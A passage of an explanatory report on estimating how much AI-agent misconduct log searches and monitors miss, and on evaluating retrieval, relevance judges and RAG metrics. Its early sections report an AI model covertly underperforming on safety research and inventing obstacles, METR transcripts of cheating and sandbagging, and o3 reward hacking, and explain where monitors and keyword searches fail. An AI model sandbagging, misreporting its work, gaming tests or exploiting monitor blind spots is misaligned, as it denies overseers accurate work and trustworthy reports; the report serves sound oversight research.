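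### Why 63% and 76% are not recall figures for the whole collection

Nobody can calculate recall for the whole collection, because nobody knows how many cases it contains. Min and colleagues' percentages cover only the cases that one cheap model found in the few hundred sessions it read.

The true recall of coded search could be lower or higher than its recall measured against direct reading. Suppose a model reading the transcripts directly finds 80% of all cases of false reassurance, and coded search retrieves 63% of those. If the model missed the remaining 20% because they were subtle, they may also leave few signs for a program to detect. If coded search retrieves only 30% of them, its overall recall is 56% (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.3). But the model may have missed them because they were deep inside long transcripts, which wouldn't hinder a program. If coded search retrieves 90% of them,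 its overall recall is 68%.

The samples are also small. If the cases are independent, 42 out of 67 is consistent with a true rate from about 51% to 73%, and 31 out of 41 is consistent with about 61% to 86%. Even eight out of eight is weak evidence, because a search that retrieves 70% of cases would retrieve all eight about 6% of the time.

The choice of behaviours probably makes the results look better than they would for misconduct in general. Min and colleagues selected behaviours for their catalogue partly because they could be located through visible events, and all three of these anchors came from that catalogue. The system's scope excludes behaviours that require someone to inspect every session. An agent that quietly does poor work may leave no error or suspicious command to search for.

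### What a full reading misses

A model that reads everything may not recognise poor work either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's account of such a case from November 2026. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles during safety research. The company's monitors didn't flag this as misalignment, and in most of these sessions Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

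A single transcript of this kind can look like ordinary incompetence. OpenAI compared matched coding tasks and found that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. A monitor that judges each transcript separately can't make that comparison.

Reading every log also produces false alarms. METR's *MALT* (2025), a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts, includes runs in which models cheated or deliberately underperformed. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of these runs while flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

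Suppose 200 of a company's 100,000 sessions contain misconduct. A monitor that catches 85% of bad sessions finds 170 of them, but if it also flags 5% of harmless sessions, it produces about 5,000 false alarms, and human reviewers have to check about 30 sessions for every real case they find. If a search first narrows the collection to 1,000 candidates, the same false-alarm rate produces fewer than 50 false alarms. The rate would probably be higher in practice because the candidates resemble misconduct, but even at 20% there would be fewer than 200. Monitors have probably improved since 2025, which would make it more attractive to have them read every session.

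Search therefore saves reviewers' time as well as tokens, and a team can use the savings to have a stronger model read the candidates. A coded search also returns the same sessions every time, and anyone can inspect the rule that excluded the rest. Dubois and colleagues list two basic open questions about model scanners: how much their results vary between runs, and how much their reliability declines as transcripts get longer.

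### Estimating how many cases a search missed

Suppose the company searches its 100,000 sessions and the search retrieves 63% of the 200 cases, or 126. The confirmation step accepts 90% of these, so the team sees only about 113 cases and misses the other 87. The search never retrieved 74 of the missed cases, and the confirmation step wrongly rejected 13.

Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the sessions that a scanner did not flag. If the team flagged only the 113 real cases, a random sample of 3,000 of the remaining sessions would contain 2.6 missed cases on average (3,000 × 87 / 99,887), with a 7% chance of containing none.

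Finding no cases in the sample would still leave a lot of uncertainty. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n when a sample of n items contains no cases. Here that limit is 0.1%, or about 100 missed cases in the whole collection, so the search's recall, including the confirmation step, could be as low as 53% (113 / 213).

If the reviewers found three cases in the sample, the best estimate would be 100 missed cases, but the 95% interval would run from about 20 to 290, so recall could be anywhere from 28% to 85%. To rule out more than ten missed cases, the team would have to read about 26,000 sessions, a quarter of the collection, and find no cases. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every case they read.

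A team can estimate the total number of cases by comparing two searches. Suppose a second search, using a different method, finds 100 of the 200 cases, and 57 of them are among the 113 the first search found. The first search evidently finds about 57% of cases, so the estimated total is 113 / 0.57, or about 198. Biologists use the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

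The estimate is good only if the two searches are independent. They usually aren't, because both find the obvious cases more easily. If 80 of the second search's cases were already in the first set, the estimated total would be only 141, and the team would believe it had missed 28 cases instead of 87.

The MALT data suggest that log search can miss many cases in practice. METR looked for bad runs among its existing transcripts by checking unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and using some automated classification. The dataset contains 171 bad runs that nobody had prompted and 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless but had not checked by hand. METR expects about 6% of those presumed-harmless labels to be wrong, which would mean about 490 more bad runs and that METR had identified only about a quarter of the total. This calculation is rough because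 the 6% is itself an estimate. METR was also building a test set rather than trying to find every case, and many of the missed runs may involve mild problems such as giving up early.

### Planted cases

Teams can also measure recall by planting known cases in the logs and counting how many the search retrieves. If a team plants 100 cases and the search retrieves 63, the 95% interval for its recall on such cases is about 53% to 72%. When misconduct is this rare, a random sample of real sessions would have to be very large to be as precise. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples when a category is rare or missing from the real data.

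The result applies to real misconduct only if the planted cases resemble it. METR created 1,505 of the MALT runs by instructing models to misbehave, for example by sabotaging a task or refusing certain kinds of work. All the runs of deliberate underperformance came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its written reasoning often mentioned the instructions, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. In one example, the edited reasoning still includes "I want to sabotage this task". A keyword search would easily find that sentence, but a model that sabotaged its work unprompted might never write it. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and may lack realism.

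If the planted cases are obvious, a team can greatly overestimate how much misconduct it has found. Suppose the search retrieves 95 of the 100 planted cases but only 63% of the real ones. After allowing for the confirmation step, the team would think it had found 85.5% of all misconduct (0.95 × 0.90). It would estimate a total of 132 cases from the 113 it found, and believe it had missed only 19.

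Planted cases can also make a search look worse than it is, for instance if the invented transcripts lack the error messages that real ones contain. Real cases discovered another way, such as through a user's complaint, make better test material, though they are still likely to be more noticeable than cases nobody reported. It helps if whoever writes the planted cases has not seen the search rules, because someone who wrote a keyword list will tend to use the same keywords in the examples.

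### Sampling across groups

Misconduct is often concentrated in certain kinds of task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model gained higher scores by exploiting flaws in its tests. METR found this in 0.7% of o3's runs on a set of tasks called HCAST, although it may have missed some cases. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the entire scoring function there.

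A team can use such differences by sampling each group separately. Suppose that 60 of the company's 87 missed cases come from a group of 2,000 sessions in which the agent could see how it would be scored. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole collection would include only about 60 sessions from this group and about two of its missed cases. If the team instead reads 1,500 sessions from this group and 1,500 from the rest, it will find about 45 of the group's missed cases and correctly estimate the total at about 60.

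The drawback is that the team learns less about the other 98,000 sessions, which contain the remaining 27 missed cases. A sample of 1,500 of these sessions will most likely include none of those cases, and by the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with nearly 200 missed cases. The team also has to weight each group by its size. If it combined the two samples without weighting, it would find 45 cases in 3,000 sessions and estimate that it had missed about 1,500 in the whole collection.

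The choice of groups to sample from also matters. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading transcripts with different lengths and scores, including successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. A team that instead chooses groups based on the cases its search has already found will sample mostly from the kinds of transcripts where the search works well.

### Patterns that nobody searched for

For all of these checks, the team must already know what kind of misconduct it is looking for. Corpus-level trace diagnostics tries to discover patterns across a whole collection of transcripts. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides this work among several AI agents. Agents called scouts read a small sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses about what goes wrong. Other agents, called investigators, each test one hypothesis on every transcript,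 using a language model to extract the relevant details and ordinary code to compare groups, such as successful and failed runs. The final report gives the frequency of each confirmed pattern and cites the transcripts that show it.

In one set of 112 transcripts, agents used Python to answer expert-level academic questions and got the answer wrong. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. A search for error messages would find none of these 94 cases.

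Testing a hypothesis on every transcript means that no case is lost in a preliminary search, although the model can still misread a transcript. The weak point is the sample used to generate hypotheses, which may contain no misconduct. If misconduct occurs in 0.2% of sessions, as in the company's logs, a sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including a case, and a sample of 300 has a 45% chance. The method is therefore better suited to common failures than to rare misconduct, unless a scout proposes the right hypothesis without having seen an example.

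Manglik and colleagues also had no complete list of patterns to measure their system against. They pooled the findings of all the systems they compared and calculated what share of the pool each report covered. A pattern that every system missed would therefore not lower any score. They acknowledge that this measure is not independent and leave it out of their main results.

There is better evidence that the reports are useful. Experts who used the system's reports to modify an AI agent raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for experts who used reports from the best competing system. But fixing a few common failures can produce a gain of that size, even if the report misses every rare one.

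## What retrieval and grounding scores can show

Like Manglik and colleagues, people who test search tools have no complete list to score against, because nobody can read millions of documents for each query.

### How testers decide what counts as relevant

Testers usually work with a test collection, which has a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and a list of the documents relevant to each topic. Many well-known collections come from TREC, an evaluation series that the US standards agency NIST has run every year since 1991. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes how NIST identifies the relevant documents by pooling. For each topic, every participating system returns a ranked list of documents, and NIST combines the top documents from these lists into a pool. The person who wrote the topic then reads the pool and marks the relevant documents.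 A typical evaluation needs about six trained contractors for two to four weeks.

A pool can be quite shallow. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a 2025 evaluation of AI-written reports in which the pool held the top three documents from each search and the top three that each report cited for each sentence.

Scoring programs generally treat documents outside the pool as irrelevant, and most of them probably are, because no system ranked them highly. In one TREC collection, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document in the pool, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one.

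But the guess works against a new kind of retriever. Suppose all the pooled systems matched words, and none returned the Ruritanian ministry's notice about "consular charges". An embedding model that ranks the notice first gets no credit for it.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker whose score was probably too low because assessors hadn't judged all its results. The paper compares several rerankers on TREC data, including Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before it scores a passage. On the 2021 data, human assessors had judged 97% of the top ten results from another reranker, RankLLaMA 7B, but only 76% of those from Rank1 7B. The unjudged results, about 2.4 of Rank1's top ten, counted as irrelevant, so its precision at 10 could be up to 0.24 too low. Meng and colleagues suspect that many of these passages are relevant. A tester who can't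 get such passages judged can at least report two scores, one that counts them all as irrelevant and one that counts them all as relevant.

Unjudged documents can also make recall look too high. If a collection has eight relevant documents and the pool contains only four of them, a search that returns three of those four and none of the others has a measured recall of 0.75 but a true recall of 0.375.

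### Letting language models judge relevance

A language model can label far more documents than NIST's contractors can, for much less money. The best-known tool for this is UMBRELA, which uses GPT-4o to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Upadhyay and colleagues used it to score 75 search systems from TREC 2024 and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human labels. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace human ones for comparing systems.

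Later results support the basic finding. Meng and colleagues compared UMBRELA with human assessors on five years of TREC data and found that the two rankings of systems by average precision agreed closely, with a tau of 0.85 to 0.95. The individual labels agreed much less, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.42 to 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Different sets of labels can rank systems in the same order because many labeling errors affect all systems alike. For example, if two retrievers have a true precision of 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge accepts 90% of relevant passages and 30% of irrelevant ones, the measured scores are 0.66 and 0.54. The order is right, but both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of model-generated labels and found that many kept the order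 of the systems but differed in the absolute scores they gave.

The errors mostly overstate relevance. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models called a passage relevant against the human label in 19% to 45% of cases and made the opposite error in only 2% to 11%. The models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a tester could not have used confidence to remove the bad labels. Larger models may do better, but the task is still hard. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the best of 36 automatic entries had an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with human assessors on long, detailed queries.

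*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection, found that relevance labels made by a model were good enough to compare systems on measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but inadequate for precision at 10 or recall at 10. Upadhyay and colleagues had better results for recall at 100, though *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that agreement was lower on individual topics. A fact-checker that passes ten passages to its judge depends on recall at 10, so its developer should be wary of a recall figure based on such labels.

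### When the judge and the retriever are the same kind of model

Soboroff's objection would apply even to a judge that made few errors. Deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it, so anyone who trusts a model's relevance labels could use that model to rank the results. That ranking would get a perfect score because the same model produced the answer key. A better retriever would score lower. If it ranked the notice about "consular charges" first and the judge model had labelled it irrelevant, the test would record an error.

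One reply is that a large model may be practical for grading a few thousand passages but too slow to search a whole index. Soboroff accepts that a judge with information the tested systems lack can give a useful measurement. But many developers already use a language model to rerank their results, and the judge doesn't have that advantage if it is the same model.

Clarke and Dietz entered a system in TREC 2024 to demonstrate the problem. The system collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 searches, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. It ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

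They also simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reranked each system's results with UMBRELA's labels, then scored them with the same labels. Among the top 60 systems, tau fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. The reranking also improved the systems by the human labels, so UMBRELA was a good reranker, but its labels could not be used to measure how much the reranking had helped. This simulation is an extreme case, since a reranker built on a different model would share only some of the judge's errors.

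Clarke and Dietz also point out that tau was only 0.51 among the top 20 original systems, which means the two sets of labels ranked about a quarter of the pairs of systems in a different order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had judged only 27 queries and the best systems had similar scores. Two groups of human assessors might have disagreed nearly as often. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise.

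Meng and colleagues found more recent evidence of circularity when they used eight rerankers from three families to judge one another. Each judge tended to give its highest scores to its own rankings and those of its family. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA ranked itself first and the 13-billion version second, and the larger model reversed the order. A model that grades by its own ranking scores is almost bound to favor itself, but the bias also affected scores for other systems. Judges from the two older families sometimes rated Rank1 little better than plain BM25, although human labels put it well ahead.

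Labels generated by a model are therefore good enough to reject a poor retriever, but they are a bad way to choose between two good ones, especially if one of them uses the same model as the judge.

### Faithfulness, context precision and context recall

A company that builds a checker for its own documents rarely has a test collection. Many developers instead use a library of automatic metrics, such as the open-source Ragas, in which a language model does the grading. Three of its metrics are especially common:

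- Faithfulness, as Ragas' *Faithfulness* defines it, is the number of claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support, divided by the total number of claims in the answer.
- Context recall, defined in Ragas' *Context Recall*, is the number of claims in a reference answer that the retrieved passages support, divided by the total number of claims in the reference answer.
- Context precision, defined in Ragas' *Context Precision*, is the sum of (precision at k × v) over all ranks k, divided by the number of relevant passages retrieved. Here v is 1 if the passage at rank k is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

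Context precision measures whether relevant passages are ranked ahead of irrelevant ones. If the first and fourth of five passages are relevant, it is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. If only the first is relevant, it is 1.0, although ordinary precision at 5 would be 0.2. The score doesn't fall when irrelevant passages follow the relevant ones or when an important passage is missing. To decide what is relevant, the grading model compares each passage with a reference answer or, if there is none, with the answer the system gave.

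The grading model can also give scores that are too high. In one example in the Ragas documentation, the reference answer states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the only retrieved passage states that Paris is the capital of France. The passage doesn't mention the tower, but the context recall score is 1.0.

Even a perfect grader would miss an outdated source. Suppose a user asks what a Ruritanian tourist visa costs and how long it takes. The packet contains the ministry's fee page from May, followed by an article about beaches. The assistant copies the fee page and answers that the visa costs $60 and takes ten working days. The fee is now $75, but the processing time hasn't changed. The table shows how this answer scores against reference material from May and against current reference material. It includes another Ragas metric, factual correctness, which compares the claims in the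 answer with those in the reference answer.

| Score | Question it answers | May reference | Current reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the passages support the answer? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context precision, judged against the system's answer | Do the passages that fit the answer come first? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context recall | Do the passages support the reference answer? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Factual correctness | Does the answer match the reference answer? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
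| Recall at 5 for the fee | Did the search return the passages that annotators marked as stating the fee? | 1.0 | 0 |

Faithfulness is perfect in both columns because the metric doesn't use the reference. If the assistant had learned the new fee in training and answered $75, faithfulness would drop to 0.5. A developer who used this score to choose between two models would pick the one that repeats old pages. The score would be just as high if a fact-checker used a copy of the same page to approve the $60 answer.

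A source can be current and still be the wrong one to cite. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes a tool that writes reports on emissions from two Dutch coke plants and cites the permit conditions that may apply. With hybrid retrieval, 58.1% of the reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. Adding a reranker and moving the other plant's conditions to the bottom of the list reduced this to zero, but the faithfulness of the full reports only rose from 0.82 to 0.83, and context precision fell from 0.96 to 0.95.

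Faithfulness for the legal sections alone rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but that would not have told a developer that the reports cited the wrong plant. Jurkevicius and Hsu found the error because they had labelled each condition by plant and checked for it specifically. (The filter used the same labels as the check, so the zero shows that the filter worked, not that the remaining citations were the right ones.)

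### How the scores compare with human judgement

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from four libraries, Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik, with human scores. A single question-answering system answered 96 questions about a French telecoms company's internal documents, and two people rated each answer from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.85, which is roughly the highest correlation with human scores one could expect from an automatic metric.

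Metrics of faithfulness to the retrieved passages don't use the reference answer, so, as expected, they correlated only weakly with these ratings. RAGChecker's metrics for the whole answer correlated much more strongly. METEOR, an old measure of word overlap with the reference answer, also correlated surprisingly well.

Brabant's measure of retrieval recall had a correlation of 0.35 with the human ratings when it counted how many words of the reference passages the search had returned, but only 0.05 when it counted any passage from the right document as a success. The second method gives credit for returning the wrong page of the right manual, which doesn't help much. With 96 questions, the 95% interval for the 0.35 correlation runs from about 0.16 to 0.51, so small differences between metrics mean little.

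RAGChecker's claim recall, which is supposed to measure retrieval, correlated at nearly 0.7 with the ratings of the final answers, twice the correlation for recall itself. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly measures how easy each question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so a metric that measured only difficulty would correlate with human ratings but give every system the same score. Testing one system can't rule this out, so Brabant recommends including at least two. A weak correlation is easier to interpret, because it shows that a metric is a poor substitute for human ratings.

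Raw agreement with human labels can be just as misleading. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Mohammadi labelled 20 of the responses by hand for whether they contained any unsupported claim, and Ragas' faithfulness metric, with any score below 1 counted as a flag, matched 15 of the labels. But the metric scored all 20 responses below 1, including the five in which Mohammadi found no unsupported claim, so it did no better than a program that flags everything. Such a program would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing, and no other cut-off separated the two groups.

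The metric had counted advice, simple arithmetic and "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims. Mohammadi doesn't consider this a flaw in Ragas, because the passages don't contain such statements. But counting them as unsupported makes faithfulness a bad measure for a tool that should abstain when it lacks evidence. A judge prompt written for the task agreed with 19 of the 20 labels.

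Ragas did better in a test where it had a correct reference answer. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges* (2025), produced five versions of the answer to each of 100 questions, from a correct paraphrase to one with many planted errors. Ragas' factual correctness metric tracked the number of errors better than language models did when they graded the answers directly. The two results are compatible because factual correctness compares an answer with a reference, while faithfulness compares it with whatever the search returned.

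### Why many model labels could not replace a few human ones

Most of these scores treat retrieval and answering separately. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) models them together with three yes-or-no variables: whether the packet was complete, whether the model abstained, and whether its answer was correct. These determine a fourth variable, generator success, which is true if the model abstains on an incomplete packet or answers correctly from a complete one. A correct answer from an incomplete packet counts as a failure because the model lacked adequate evidence for it.

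The table shows results for three models that answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, using the same embedding retriever. The packet was complete for 34.7% of the questions.

| Model | Abstained | Answered correctly | Generator success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 2.8% | 23.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.6% | 24.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35.5% | 24.3% | 49.6% |

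Qwen and Apertus gave the same share of correct answers, but Qwen scored three times as high as Apertus on generator success, which measures whether a model used its evidence properly. The difference would matter greatly in a fact-checker, where a confident verdict without evidence can do more harm than an abstention.

The model can also be used to identify which labels are worth paying for. A program can detect abstentions, so once a person labels whether the packet was complete, generator success is known in three of the four possible cases. The answer needs checking only when the generator answered from a complete packet. On a fixed budget, labeling retrieval therefore improved the estimate of generator success more than labeling answers did.

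von Däniken and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could supply the labels. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two passages, it recognised 77% of the complete packets from a hybrid retriever but also accepted 19% of the incomplete ones. Only 21% of the packets were complete, so the judge reported 31% (0.77 × 0.21 + 0.19 × 0.79), and nearly half of the packets it accepted were incomplete.

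If a tester knows both error rates, the bias is easy to remove. When the judge accepts a share s of all items, including a share t of the good ones and f of the bad ones, the true share of good items is

(s − f) / (t − f)

For the retrieval labels, this gives (0.31 − 0.19) / (0.77 − 0.19), or 21%. But the tester has to estimate t and f from items that people have also labelled. The judge accepted 57% of Apertus' answers. With t at 0.88 and f at 0.43, the estimated true share is about 31%. With 200 human labels, the estimate of f has a standard error of about 4 points. If f were 0.39 or 0.47, the true share would be 37% or 24%. Extra judge labels make s more precise but do little to reduce the uncertainty about f.

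The experiment matched this prediction. Adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human-labelled items narrowed the 95% interval for generator success from 9.4 to 8.0 points, but reduced the average error only from 1.74 to 1.70 points. Interval width usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so about 75 more human-labelled items would have narrowed it as much. Labels from a better judge would help more, because t and f would be further apart, making the correction less sensitive to small errors in either.

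### Metrics with the same accuracy and different verdicts

Picking the metric with the best published accuracy may not spare a developer this work, because evaluators with similar accuracy can flag different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five evaluators that check whether a source supports a claim, using the 14 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo (76.2%) and a small specialised model called Bespoke-MiniCheck (77.4%), had almost the same average balanced accuracy. But on 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. For example, if each flags 100 claims and they have 60 in common, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%.

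Balanced accuracy hides such differences because it averages the share of supported claims a model accepts with the share of unsupported claims it catches. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. If a system made 1,000 claims, 200 of them unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would flag about 362 (0.53 × 200 + 0.32 × 800) and Bespoke-MiniCheck about 512. Counting every flagged claim as an error would therefore give an error rate of 36% with GPT-4 Turbo and 51% with Bespoke-MiniCheck, compared with a true rate of 20%.

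The errors can go in either direction. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while another evaluator with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. When Godbole and Jia scored whole summaries, counting a summary as wrong if it contained any unsupported claim, the gaps grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

All five evaluators relied heavily on wording shared between the claim and the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the source. An example of such a claim is a sentence that repeats the ministry's notice but changes $75 to $60. The evaluators also tended to reject supported claims that used different words, so a system that paraphrases well could score worse than one that copies.

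These evaluators date from 2024 or earlier, but newer judges can disagree too. Mohammadi used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade two models without an instruction to stick to the reference material. Haiku rated 54% of its own responses to the parts of each question as appropriate, and 44% of Llama 3.1 8B's. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the figures were 30% and 32%, so Haiku no longer scored higher.

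Godbole and Jia recommend checking an evaluator against human labels on data like the developer's own. They found that adjusting the evaluator's threshold on a labelled sample consistently brought its estimated error rate closer to the true one. Two evaluators adjusted this way can still flag different claims, so a developer who reads the flagged claims to diagnose errors may draw different conclusions depending on the evaluator.

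## How to test the whole tool

A developer can avoid choosing among these metrics by scoring only the tool's final verdicts against human labels. Users act on the final verdict, and this score counts every kind of error, including kinds the developer never thought to measure. It also needs no reference evidence. Scores for single stages can mislead developers about how accurate the verdicts are. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 66 FEVER claims. Hybrid search had higher recall than word matching, delivering complete evidence for 54 claims instead of 43, but it did not make the verdicts more accurate.

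But a final score doesn't show which part of the tool to fix, and it can be hard to interpret even as a comparison. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried a retriever that follows links between the people and places named in the texts, and it had the same accuracy as plain embedding search. The saved packets showed that both methods had given the judge the same passages for all 293 claims, so the comparison couldn't show whether passages found through links would improve accuracy.

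A tool can also fail while its score stays normal, a problem that *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) names in its title. One example is the monitor that kept its 90% accuracy while it caught fewer and fewer errors. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught if someone had installed it. A stale index is usually the second kind, because a developer can detect it by comparing a sample of stored pages with the live ones.

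A buyer deciding whether to use a tool mainly needs the final score, while a developer deciding what to improve also needs measurements of each stage. Measuring the stages takes little extra work if the tool saves its packets and the judge's replies. Most of the work is in collecting the reference evidence, which annotators have to do for each claim.

### Three conditions on the same claims

The most informative basic test is to run the same judge on the same claims three times, changing only the evidence. Suppose the results are as follows.

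| Condition | What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The claim alone | 55% |
| Retrieved evidence | The claim and the tool's own packet | 65% |
| Reference evidence | The claim and the passages that annotators marked | 82% |

Search adds 10 points to the accuracy the judge achieves from memory and the wording of the claims. Imperfect retrieval lowers accuracy by 17 points, from 82% to 65%. The remaining 18 points of error would persist even with perfect retrieval, so a better search engine could not raise this tool's accuracy above about 82%.

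The 10-point gain is a net figure. For example, search may have corrected 25 of every 100 verdicts and made 15 wrong that the judge would have got right without search. A developer should count both, because the newly wrong verdicts show where the judge followed bad passages, and a rule for ignoring weak evidence might recover some of them.

Using the same claims throughout also makes the comparison more precise. With 200 claims, the 17-point gap is 34 verdicts. If the reference evidence corrected 44 verdicts and made 10 correct ones wrong, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 24 points. With a separate set of 200 claims for each condition, the interval would run from about 9 to 25 points. Either way, 200 claims are enough to show that retrieval matters here, but too few to detect an improvement of two or three points.

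The test can't fully separate retrieval from judgement. Reference evidence may be incomplete or out of date. If it fails to settle 8% of the claims, up to 8 of the 18 points attributed to the judge come from gaps in the evidence. Wrong labels also add to the errors attributed to the judge. Reference evidence may also be easier to read than web pages, as it is on AVeriTeC. In that case, part of the 17 points attributed to retrieval comes from the judge's difficulty reading web pages.

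A fourth condition, which helps with the reading problem, replaces only the lowest-ranked passages in the retrieved packet with the original pages that contain the evidence. If accuracy is 74%, then about 9 of the 17 points came from missing evidence. The other 8 came from the surrounding passages or from the difference between a raw page and an annotator's summary.

Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) show in *IRB* how to run part of this test on recent facts. Their program turned sentences from 2,000 Wikipedia articles into questions, using the sources that the sentences cite as reference documents. It produced 1,838 questions for about $18, and people who checked a sample of 200 judged 94.5% of the sample sound. On questions with sources from 2025, GPT-5 answered 30.4% correctly without evidence and 83.5% with retrieved documents. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 5.1% and 71.9%.

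They also split the results obtained with retrieval by whether the top five documents included every reference document. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct, wrong or withheld for four of the eight models.

| Model | All found: correct | Wrong | Withheld | Some missed: correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 15.5 | 1.8 | 55.4 | 18.1 | 26.5 |
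| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 16.6 | 4.0 | 45.3 | 15.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 | 22.4 | 3.4 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 30.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.2 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

Do and colleagues conclude that the models are already reliable readers and that developers should concentrate on retrieval. Most of the lost answers became abstentions, but the rate of wrong answers also rose for six of the eight models, by up to 11 points. The split compares different questions, and those on which retrieval fails may be harder to answer anyway.

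The 55.4% for GPT-5 suggests that the list of reference documents was incomplete. Without any evidence, the model answered only about 36% of all the questions correctly, so many of the searches counted as failures must have found something useful. A tester who counted every missed reference document as missing evidence would overstate how often retrieval failed.

### Items with an old and a new answer

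Ordinary test claims rarely show whether a tool is up to date, because most facts don't change. A tester can add dated items, each with an old answer, a new answer and the date of the change. One item on the Ruritanian visa fee, for example, yields three claims to check in September.

| Claim | Right verdict | Likely reason for the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The visa costs $60 | Refuted | The tool relied on an old page or an old memory |
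| The visa costs $75 | Supported | The tool relied on an old page or an old memory |
| The visa cost $60 in June | Supported | The tool applied the new fee to the past |

The test needs all three claims because a tool that rejects everything gets the $60 claim right, and a tool that always trusts the newest page gets the first two right but gets the one about June wrong. The tester should record abstentions separately, since a tool that declines to confirm $75 does less harm than one that confirms $60.

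Testing with recent facts also keeps a judge from passing from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a set of 335 questions for search agents, each of which depends on something published in the previous 90 days. The writers started from public records such as film databases, security notices and earthquake reports, and left out famous events because models may learn about them quickly. Reviewers removed a question if they could replace all its recent sources with older ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

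Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. On BrowseComp, an older test of the same type, six models given four attempts each answered 20% to 45% of the questions without search. With search, eleven models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved almost the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves. However, search engines may omit obscure pages from the past few weeks or rank them poorly, so the loss of memorised answers may not explain the whole drop.

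Some models also ranked differently on the two tests. GLM 5.1 led the seven open models on BrowseComp with 68.0% but scored 33.9% on the new questions. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last among the seven (51.4%) to second (37.6%). The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With eleven models, that difference could easily be due to chance, so this is only suggestive evidence that BrowseComp ranks search ability wrongly.

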